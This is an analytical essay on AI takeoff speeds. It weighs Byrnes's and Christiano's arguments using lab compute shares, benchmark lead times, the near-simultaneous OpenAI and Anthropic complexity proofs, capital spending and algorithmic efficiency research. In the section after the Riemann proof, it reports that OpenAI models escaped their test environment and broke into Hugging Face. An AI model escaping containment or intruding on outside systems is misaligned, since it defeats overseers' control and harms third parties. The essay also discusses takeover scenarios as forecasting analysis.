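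Byrnes treats this as Christiano's standard reply and concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. His main comparison is with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was published in 1859 and has carried a $1 million prize since 2000. Nobody had proved it when Byrnes wrote, which he finds unsurprising because it is hard. He thinks even billions of dollars might not have been enough to solve it. The proof could still be short, he argues, because many proofs are simple once someone has found them.

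A commenter on the post thought Byrnes had answered the weaker form of the objection. The stronger form is that an inefficient version of the new approach will come first. Someone will run it on a large cluster, perhaps combined with a language model, well over a year before superintelligence fits on a gaming card. That version would already automate much of AI research, so people would notice it. The commenter also pointed out that language models, too, have a simple core that a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took many years of work.

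Byrnes had challenged anyone who expects smooth progress to name the bottleneck that would keep it slow, and the commenter named compute efficiency, meaning how much capability a system gets from a given amount of computation. The first version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain. Closing that gap would take about ten doublings of efficiency, or nearly seven years at one doubling every eight months. Closing it within Byrnes's two years would require a doubling about every ten weeks.

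Byrnes answered that an inefficient version would impress nobody until it was nearly finished. He also doubted that mixing in imitation would help, because a person who automatically repeated whatever others said would learn less. He compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. The commenter replied that this comparison suggests a different future, in which language models first do a large share of human work and the new approach then overtakes them using enormous computing power.

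Another commenter argued that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Someone else replied that engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece. Both points can be true, because researchers need not come to understand the brain's parts in the order evolution built them.

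### After the Riemann proof

An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof supports part of Byrnes's comparison, since a famous problem with a large reward stayed open for 167 years before being solved. It also counts against his expectation that AI tools would remain ordinary aids to research, like a search engine or a programming library. He had said that even if language models found the new approach themselves, the danger would begin after that.

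Language models have also become better at acting alone. 余 reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models found weaknesses in the closed environment where the company was testing them, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This is still far short of founding a billion-dollar company. Byrnes has not changed his view. In a note added to the post that month, he argued that language models improve slowly and cumulatively because they rely on data and computing power, and that a brain-like AI would not share this reliance.

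Even if Byrnes is right about the new approach, better language models make the jump smaller. The new approach attracts attention only when it does something language models can't, so the stronger they are, the longer it may stay obscure and the less it adds to the frontier when it overtakes them. Stronger models could also help look for it, which would favour companies with large computing budgets over a small team. But if models from different companies make the same mistakes, they may also overlook the same ideas.

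## Are a few frontier labs enough competition?

Testing an unusual idea at the frontier takes enormous computing power, and few companies have it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five American developers were using at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last column shows each estimate as a share of all the AI computing power then running worldwide, which was roughly 16 million H100 equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

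| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

No single company dominates. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's share of the group's total, adding up the squares and dividing one by the sum. For these five the result is 4.5, close to the 5 that equal shares would give. The estimates count chips that serve customers as well as those used for research and training, which took only about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

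The order may have changed since. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Chinese developers have far less computing power and AI revenue than their American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Even so, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all released models in April 2026 that were less than a year behind the best American ones.

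### Why a second rival matters more than a tenth

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss studied doctors, plumbers, tyre dealers and similar businesses in 202 isolated American towns for *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991). They worked out how many customers a town needed to support one business of a given type, two, three and so on. If a newcomer forces prices down, each business needs more customers to survive. Most of the increase came with the second or third business, and once a town had three to five, another made little difference.

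The race formula gives the same pattern for leads. If each lab succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year, a lone lab's lead would never end. Adding a second lab brings the average lead to two years, while going from nine labs to ten shortens the average by only about ten days.

More intense competition can also discourage firms that have fallen behind. Philippe Aghion and four colleagues showed this in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), using data on British industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

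Their explanation starts with two firms. Suppose a firm with better technology than its rival earns $10 billion a year, and the rival earns nothing. If the two are level and compete gently, each earns $5 billion, so pulling ahead is worth an extra $5 billion, and so is catching up. If they compete fiercely, each earns only $1 billion when level, so pulling ahead is worth $9 billion and catching up only $1 billion. Fierce competition therefore pushes level firms to innovate, but gives a firm that is behind little reason to catch up. Over time, more industries end up with a clear leader and a discouraged follower, so total innovation falls. Aghion and his colleagues found that technological gaps between firms were indeed wider in more competitive industries.

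The inverted U itself may not be general. When Aamir Hashmi repeated the test on American manufacturers in 2013, he found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation. The two-firm story is still useful for AI because it draws attention to how much a lab in second place can earn, which at present is a great deal. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI and Google held the top scores on Epoch AI's general index for most of that time. As long as customers want more AI than the leader can supply, followers have good reason to keep spending.

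### How long are the leads?

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The scores and release dates below come from Epoch AI, with the last row taken from its *AI software progress*. The top score rose by 16 points from August 2025 to September 2026, or about 0.28 a week. The last column uses that rate to convert each margin into time.

| Date | Top model | Best model from another company | Lead |
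|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | OpenAI's GPT-5, 150.0 | 12 weeks |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | 3 weeks |
| 19 February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.9 | 3 weeks |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.6 | 4 weeks |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.6 | 10 weeks |
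| 16 September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 166 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 164 | 7 weeks |

These leads are much shorter than the 11 months for which GPT-4 had no public equal in 2023. They are also smaller than the measurement error, since Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 155.8 to 167.5. Who leads also depends on the subject. In September GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Meta was only about nine weeks behind the best model in April 2026, when its Muse Spark scored 155.1.

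Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, are further behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the gap has averaged four months since January, up from three in their organisation's October 2025 estimate. The gap in cybersecurity skills was six to seven months by October 2026.

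Such figures depend a lot on the method. The average open-weight gap was also eight points, which at the frontier's usual pace is closer to six and a half months than four. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models come out at intervals, so there is rarely an earlier frontier model with exactly the same score as the follower. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 on 20 April 2026. The frontier had stood at 150.0 since GPT-5 in August 2025 and jumped to 153.5 with Gemini 3 Pro in November. Kimi was therefore five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro, more than eight counting from GPT-5, and nearly seven interpolating linearly between the two.

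Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models disagree for similar reasons:

- Epoch AI finds an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that time was American.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a GPT-5 that was eight months older, and that the gap was widening. The Decoder notes that independent measurements show it staying about the same.
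- Stanford's AI Index put the difference in performance at 2.7% in 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

The Stanford figure doesn't contradict the others, because a gap in test scores can shrink while a gap in time stays the same. As scores approach the top of a test, a model that is seven months behind trails by fewer and fewer points. The time gap matters more for the argument about competition, and it seems to have changed little.

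### Two labs refute the same hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether any setting of n on–off switches satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. In 1999 Uwe Schöning published an algorithm that needs about 2^(0.415n), and twenty years later the best known algorithm needed about 2^(0.386n). The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that the number multiplying n could never fall to zero. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume this hypothesis or a stronger version.

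On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). OpenAI published first, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is a constant times n log log n/√(log n), so the number multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Anthropic's paper gives the same bound.

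The two labs probably made their discoveries about as close together as they announced them. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) gives the same date for OpenAI's discovery, but no source. It also cites a *Science* report that OpenAI's first version was unreadable and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. OpenAI's paper is dated 25 October, so its model must have had a proof by about the middle of the month.

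The timing is good evidence that neither lab was far ahead in this kind of mathematics. If the second lab had needed another six months on average, a gap of ten days or less would have had a one in twenty chance. It happened again a month later, on 23 November, when Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1970s conjecture about how hard certain algebraic formulas are to compute, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs give different bounds, which suggests that neither lab simply copied the other.

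However, announcements can make labs look closer than they are. A lab that has kept a result to itself has a strong reason to publish as soon as a rival does, so results found months apart can be announced together. A rumour of success might also prompt another lab to set its models to the same problem. People also remember ties more readily than results that one lab reached first. In the same autumn, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, and Anthropic proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. A fair estimate of the labs' leads would have to include every such result and establish how far behind the other lab was each time.

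You also can't tell from a near-tie how large an advance was. Between 1999 and 2019 the number multiplying n fell by about 0.0014 a year. At that rate it would have taken more than 250 years to reach zero, so by AI Impacts' method reaching zero was one of the larger jumps on record. Two companies did it in the same month. Having a close rival kept either from getting a lead, but it did not make the advance more gradual.

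On a practical measure there was no jump. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 switches and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem. Whether the AI models' underlying ability jumped is a separate question, since even a model that improves smoothly will go suddenly from failing to solving a given problem once it becomes good enough.

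### How leads disappear

Companies have long learned their rivals' secrets fairly quickly. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals usually knew the details of a new product or process within about a year, and knew of a decision to develop one within 12 to 18 months. Leads in AI are shorter than that, so either information leaks faster in AI or the labs are finding similar things independently.

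Ideas spread between labs fastest through publication. Within two days of the announcements about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Rivals can learn what is possible even from a product release, and they can train their own models on the product's answers. Staff who change employers spread ideas more slowly, but they bring knowledge that no paper contains, such as which experiments failed. Someone who knows that nine of ten approaches don't work can save a new employer months of computing time without taking any code.

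Shared suppliers make it hard for any lab to have better equipment than the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Anthropic has long rented from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI now rents from both, and from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Google and SpaceXAI are selling computing power to a company whose models compete with their own. This makes sense for the supplier when the rent is worth more than the advantage it gives up, but it also lets a lab with enough money close a gap in computing power within months.

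### What could make leads last

A lab could keep its best model to itself. Wright (2026), in *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough*, reports that OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI announced this eight days before Epoch AI put Astra at the top of its index, two points ahead of Anthropic, so the index left out the best model anyone had. Anthropic had an internal model too, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the real gap was larger or smaller than two points. Rivals can't copy a model they can't see, and a lab could also be using its unreleased model to speed up its own research.

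Scarce chips could reduce the number of labs able to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and both labs' shares are growing. In Epoch AI's illustration, their joint share starts at 20% and their computing power quadruples each year while the world total triples. They would then have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Long before then, other developers would struggle to rent enough chips at any price. However, Epoch AI expects the two labs' growth to slow as they use up the available supply.

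The effect of a coordinated slowdown depends on who takes part. If only the leading American labs paused, developers of open-weight models could close a four-month gap in about four months. If everyone paused, the ranking would stay the same, and the leader would not have to compete to keep its place. An agreement that limited releases but not internal research would be worse for the continuity argument than either, because the labs' internal capabilities could diverge while their products looked equally good.

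### When a few labs are enough

Three to five labs can be enough to keep leads to weeks or months if they can all afford the same experiments, see one another's results and profit from being second. For improvements that everyone expects, such as training a larger model or giving it more time to reason, all three conditions hold now. If each of five labs has a 90% chance of pursuing such an improvement, at least two almost certainly will.

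The number of labs matters much more for unusual ideas. If each of five labs independently has only a 10% chance of trying an idea, the chance that at least one tries it is 41%, compared with 88% for twenty labs. When at least one does, the chance that only one does is about 80% with five labs and about 31% with twenty. If a lab is alone in trying an idea and it works, no rival will be close to matching it until something leaks. Herding probably makes the frontier labs' choices less independent than this assumes, so even 41% may be too high.

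## Does heavy AI spending leave easy gains?

Few companies can afford to test an unusual idea at the frontier, but those few have far more money than anyone had in 2021. Christiano expected this growth in spending. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he bet on something more like trillions before the end. He expected that a newcomer would then face an industry that had already invested trillions, so nobody could leap ahead as DeepMind had with AlphaGo. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending went from "$100B of R&D ever to $1T in a single year".

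### What the companies spent

Capital spending is what a company pays for long-lived assets such as buildings, machines and chips. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend the most. The table takes their 2022 and 2023 totals from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, their 2024 and 2025 totals from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and the 2026 forecast from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. The other series, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), covers money flowing into AI companies through acquisitions, private investment, minority stakes and share offerings.

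| Year | Capital spending, four firms | Multiple of previous year | Corporate investment in AI | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | 1.2 | $253 billion | 0.7 |
| 2023 | $154 billion | 0.97 | $201 billion | 0.8 |
| 2024 | $251 billion | 1.6 | $253 billion | 1.3 |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 1.7 | $582 billion | 2.3 |
| 2026 (forecast) | $720–740 billion | 1.7–1.8 | | |

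Total capital spending fell slightly in the year after ChatGPT's release, when Meta and Amazon's cloud business both cut back, and Google took more than a year to speed up its building. Spending has grown steadily since then. Epoch AI added up the cash purchases and new equipment leases in the filings of the same four companies plus Oracle, and found that the total grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extends that trend to $770 billion for the five companies in 2026. The four without Oracle are forecasting only a little less.

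Construction delays probably help keep the curve smooth. Microsoft recently lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so even a company that wants to spend faster may have to wait.

### Research and serving customers

Much of this money has little to do with research. Amazon spent about $38 billion of its 2025 total outside its cloud business, partly on warehouses. Companies also use the chips to run advertising systems and answer customers' questions. The AI labs' own computing bills are a better guide to research spending, though most of the figures come from press reports.

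OpenAI's computing power and spending are the best documented. Its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100 equivalents, a 17-fold increase in computing power in two years. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing for training and research roughly doubled, from about $4 billion to $8.3 billion, while the cost of running its models for customers more than quadrupled, from $1.8 billion to $8 billion. The 2024 spending figures come from reports that Epoch AI collected, and the 2025 figures from Stanford HAI.

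Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. The two labs together spent $12.4 billion on research, about 3% of the four big companies' capital spending that year.

Most research computing goes toward looking for improvements. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of research computing in 2024, more than press reports suggest, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and basic research.

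OpenAI and Anthropic are both spending much more in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing, triple its 2025 total, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's bill was about $3 billion in the first quarter and was due to reach $6 billion in the second. Adding nearly $10 billion for the third quarter brings the nine-month total to about $19 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in all of 2025.

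### How close did spending come to the exception?

In Christiano's exception, one year's spending is ten times everything spent before it. If spending multiplies by *g* every year, each year's spending is *g* − 1 times the total of all earlier years. That is 0.72 times at the 72% annual growth Epoch AI measured, and twice at OpenAI's planned tripling. To reach ten times, spending would have to grow elevenfold every year or jump sharply in a single year.

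Actual spending has been far below this. The four companies had spent a total of $1.6 trillion by the end of 2025. Their 2023 spending was 0.2 times all their earlier spending. The ratio was 0.35 in 2025 and is forecast to be about 0.46 in 2026. OpenAI's research spending comes closer. The $8.3 billion it spent in 2025 was at most 2.1 times all its earlier spending on research computing. Even if all of the $50 billion planned for 2026 went to research, that would be only about four times the total through 2025.

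Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. But that would follow about $1.55 trillion of spending over the previous four years, compared with $100 billion in Christiano's exception. A tenfold leap from the present level also looks unaffordable, because it would take over $7 trillion, and the companies' free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion.

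Christiano's 2021 expectation has held up better than Yudkowsky's on total spending. It has held up less well on research spending, where the leading labs still spend tens of billions a year at most.

### How money made AlphaGo jump

A large increase in spending can produce a sudden jump in results, even without better ideas. Suppose each doubling of effort improves a program by the same amount, and effort has been growing 50% a year. A newcomer with ten times the effort would then deliver 5.7 years of progress at once (ln 10 / ln 1.5).

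Computer Go in 2015 was open to this kind of newcomer. The leading programs, Zen and Crazy Stone, were each mostly the work of one programmer. Facebook had two researchers writing a Go program. Google's DeepMind listed twenty authors on its 2016 AlphaGo paper and trained one of the program's neural networks for about three weeks on 50 graphics chips. AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs.

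DeepMind also measured how AlphaGo's strength depended on hardware. On the paper's rating scale, Crazy Stone scored 1,929, while AlphaGo scored 2,181 with one graphics chip, 2,890 with eight and 3,140 with 176. AlphaGo therefore led by 252 points on a machine a hobbyist could afford and by nearly five times as much on Google's 176-chip system. Its neural networks were also an advance, but training and running them well took resources that a lone programmer didn't have.

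Christiano said the jump was still only a few years of progress, though he admitted he didn't know much detail about what had happened. He predicted that Go ratings would look smooth if someone plotted them against research spending. Even if he was right, a person watching Go programs in 2015 would have needed to know that a rich company was about to start spending on Go to predict the jump.

The leading AI labs can't repeat this with language models as a whole, because they already spend most of what they can raise, but they can repeat it with one part of the work. An approach that gets 1% of a lab's computing power can grow a hundredfold overnight, while one that already gets half can at most double. The smooth totals in the table above would not show such shifts.

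Reasoning models learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said that o3, released in April 2025, took ten times the training computation of o1, released four months earlier. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in the computation used for ordinary training. That equals a little over two years of progress at the pace of efficiency gains that Epoch AI had measured up to 2023. Some large gains were evidently still available even though the field was already spending billions of dollars.

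### Where did compute efficiency come from?

In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. A trend this regular looks like the sum of many small improvements, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is.

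Researchers trained small transformers, replaced one component at a time with its older version, and measured how much extra computation the model then needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components each reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

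Two changes became more valuable as models grew. One was the transformer. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest standard, 29 times as much to reach a higher one and, by extrapolation, 77 times as much at the scale of 2017 models. The other change corrected a rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more training text. OpenAI researchers published the rule in 2020, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla.

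Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of 2023, the transformer was worth a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else in their account 2.6. The combined factor is about 3,360, and the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

A smooth trend can hide a large step. By one set of estimates, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year while the computation behind notable models grows 4.1-fold, so the advantage is roughly proportional to the cube root of computation. On a graph, one discovery in 2017 followed by years of steadily rising budgets looks like years of steady discovery. When it appeared, the transformer's 77-fold advantage equalled four to six years of progress, depending on the trend used. Few people would have noticed so large a jump from the test scores, because the first transformer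 beat the best earlier translation system by only about two BLEU points, 28.4 to 26.4.

These estimates come from models with at most 29 million parameters and are extrapolated to training runs many thousands of times larger. They leave out most improvements in training data and everything after 2023, and they are lower than Ho's total by a factor of 6.5. The share due to the two big changes stays above half when the researchers vary their most uncertain assumption by 25%.

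In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which builds on this work, Steven Byrnes attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, to better learning algorithms, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. His rough estimate multiplies a factor of three for mixture-of-experts designs by 1.5 for five other well-known changes and by two for whatever the study missed.

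Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could explain a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software tuned to the hardware 2.5 and better training data 8. These are guesses that multiply to 600, and other combinations would too.

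Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a much higher figure. In 2025 he guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and said that every frontier lab regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. At his pace, those steps equal about seven weeks, six months and twenty months of progress, so even his account includes some steps of more than a year. Byrnes thinks Amodei counts some gains twice, for example when engineers restore efficiency that was lost by moving to a larger cluster of chips. Byrnes has never trained a language model, as he points out, and Amodei can see unpublished results.

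### Gains that appear only at scale

An improvement that helps only in large training runs is hard to find in small ones. Suppose an idea's advantage grows with the cube root of computation, as the transformer's seems to have done. An idea that would cut the computation for a frontier model to a third would then look about 35% less efficient than the existing method in a test with 1% of that computation, and a sensible researcher would drop it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms may do worse in small tests and still win at scale, and that the largest developers gain most from such improvements.

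*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes new improvements becoming available as computing power grows. Mixture-of-experts designs may be one such improvement. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from these designs as a constant twofold, but Forethought cites two later studies that put it at 7-fold and 20-fold, and rising with scale. Scale can also remove a gain. One study found that filtering poor text out of training data helps small models but hurts large ones.

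An idea becomes more valuable the longer it goes undiscovered. With computation growing 4.1-fold a year, an idea worth a factor of 3 today would be worth a factor of about 31 in five years, so discovering it then would cause a much larger jump. But the idea would also be harder to miss. Forethought gives the example of a world where nobody had invented the transformer. Even a badly built transformer would now outperform an LSTM by so much that its first testers could hardly overlook it.

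The size of the jump therefore depends on how long an idea goes untested at the scale where it works. If somebody tried every plausible idea at full scale each year, a newly useful one would have an advantage of at most a factor of about 1.6 (the cube root of 4.1) when they found it. Nobody can afford that. The few labs that can afford any full-scale tests must choose among many ideas, and they probably choose similar ones.

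The best-documented delay is the one before the Chinchilla correction. For about two years, developers could have trained better models at no extra cost by using smaller networks and more text. Byrnes says the error probably went unnoticed because it mattered little until training runs became very large, and because exposing it took a series of expensive runs. The correction was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023, which is less than two years of progress at the pace Gundlach and colleagues estimate. The delay was therefore short and the gain moderate, roughly as Christiano would expect in a crowded field.

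### Have the easy gains gone?

Research in other fields tends to become less productive as they mature. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing the growth of an output by the number of researchers working on it. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and his colleagues found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and some areas of medicine.

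AI may show the same pattern. Corporate investment in AI was about 14 times as large in 2023 as in 2013, while the measured rate of efficiency gains stayed roughly constant. If research caused those gains, each dollar spent on it produced far less by 2023. The decline was even steeper if Gundlach and colleagues are right that larger training runs caused much of the later improvement.

This supports the view that heavy spending uses up the easy gains. An improvement that any competent team can check on a few graphics chips has probably been found by now, and most of the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested were small. But Bloom and his co-authors measured progress along existing lines, such as denser chips and higher wheat yields. A new line of research can start with easy gains, as reasoning models did years after the large labs had begun spending billions.

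Heavy spending seems to quickly exhaust the improvements that people can test cheaply, while putting others within reach that no one could have tested before. These new improvements probably come within reach gradually, because total spending has grown less than twofold a year at the large companies and two- to threefold a year at the labs. The exceptions are approaches that got almost no money until a lab decided to fund them.

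Byrnes argues that if developers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after adopting an approach, the developers of a new, brain-like AI would too, and might go from a first working version to superintelligence with little left to improve on the way. Christiano would not welcome this conclusion. At Byrnes's rate of 30% a year, though, closing the thousandfold efficiency gap that a commenter on his earlier post expected would take 26 years rather than almost seven.

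Byrnes takes slow improvement as a sign that there was little inefficiency to remove. It could equally mean that much inefficiency remains but is hard to find, in which case a crude first version would stay crude for a long time. To tell which is right, we would need to know the least computation a given ability requires, and nobody has a good estimate of that for language models.

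## Do profitable products keep the steps small?

Labs can spend tens of billions of dollars on AI research largely because investors expect each generation of models to earn money. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano turned this into an argument against sudden jumps. If someone can raise X dollars to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising X/2 to train an AI that would merely transform the world, because its owner would have collected six months of enormous profits.

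Suppose X is $100 billion, and the earlier project has $50 billion and less efficient methods. If compute efficiency doubles every eight months, the earlier model has about 30% as much effective compute as the later one. Suppose this weaker model adds 1% to world output, which is about $120 trillion a year. That is $600 billion in six months, and the owner recovers the cost by keeping a twelfth of it. If the project had a one in four chance of success, keeping a third would cover the cost on average. Christiano added a military version, in which someone spends less, gets a large military advantage earlier and uses it to seize what the later project has.

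The argument's weak point is the 1% figure, because there is no profit to collect if an AI with 30% of the computation adds nothing to output. It also assumes that customers would put the weaker AI to work within months and that investors would see the opportunity before anyone had built that AI.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky denied that something slightly worse earns only slightly less. He asked which company had almost all of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon existed and is worth a tenth as much as Amazon today. He also could not think of a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin, shared nearly all its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

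The Amazon example is weaker than it seems. Amazon's sales rose from $16 million in 1996 to $148 million in 1997 and $610 million in 1998, so Amazon itself was the earlier, smaller version. The comparison also confuses ability with market position. Shoppers have little reason to use the second-best online shop, but AI customers have paid the second- and third-best labs a great deal.

His second objection was that regulation blocks modest improvements. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is worth little if approval takes years, and an AI that builds houses would face the same laws that already stop people from building them. He thought only an invention strong enough to get around the rules would be profitable, as Bitcoin was when regulators failed to stop it. Christiano answered that AI could first transform factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and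 power lines. He thought it improbable that every country would refuse. Adoption also need not involve many companies, since Google alone was already about 1% of the American economy.

Yudkowsky also expected prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale. He said that the company that ends the world might already have the technology for a true self-driving car, and that everyone might die a few years before regulators would have approved it. Christiano replied that if powerful prototypes often came from nowhere, there should be examples in other industries. He also argued that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one would already have done so in a month.

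Yudkowsky also doubted that investors would act in time. Share prices were falling that week over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, and he had read about those troubles several weeks earlier. Stock markets have far more participants and far lower barriers to entry than AI investment, so if they react late, he saw no reason to expect AI investors to react early. Christiano noted that the market had fallen only 1.5%, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself.

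By the end of their discussion, Christiano had concluded that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a model that earned a lot of money, even if someone could do so with a model that ended the world. Revenue can therefore test Christiano's forecasts, but it is only weak evidence about Yudkowsky's.

### Coding tools since 2021

The most specific forecast was about income from Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Christiano guessed that it would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two years, and that he might bet on "literally anything else" rather than Christiano's curve. If he had to pick where income would jump, he would pick something lightly regulated, such as programming tools or romantic chatbots. They discussed a bet that Christiano would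 win if income followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it was jumpier, but they never settled the terms.

The table compares company figures with Christiano's guess, which starts from $10 million at the end of 2021. Cursor is a code editor from the start-up Anysphere. The Copilot figure is the 1.3 million paying subscribers that Microsoft reported, multiplied by $100, the price of Copilot's cheapest yearly plan.

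| Date | Tool | Revenue, annual rate | Christiano's guess, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | GitHub Copilot | At least $130 million | $40 million |
| January 2025 | Cursor | $100 million | $85 million |
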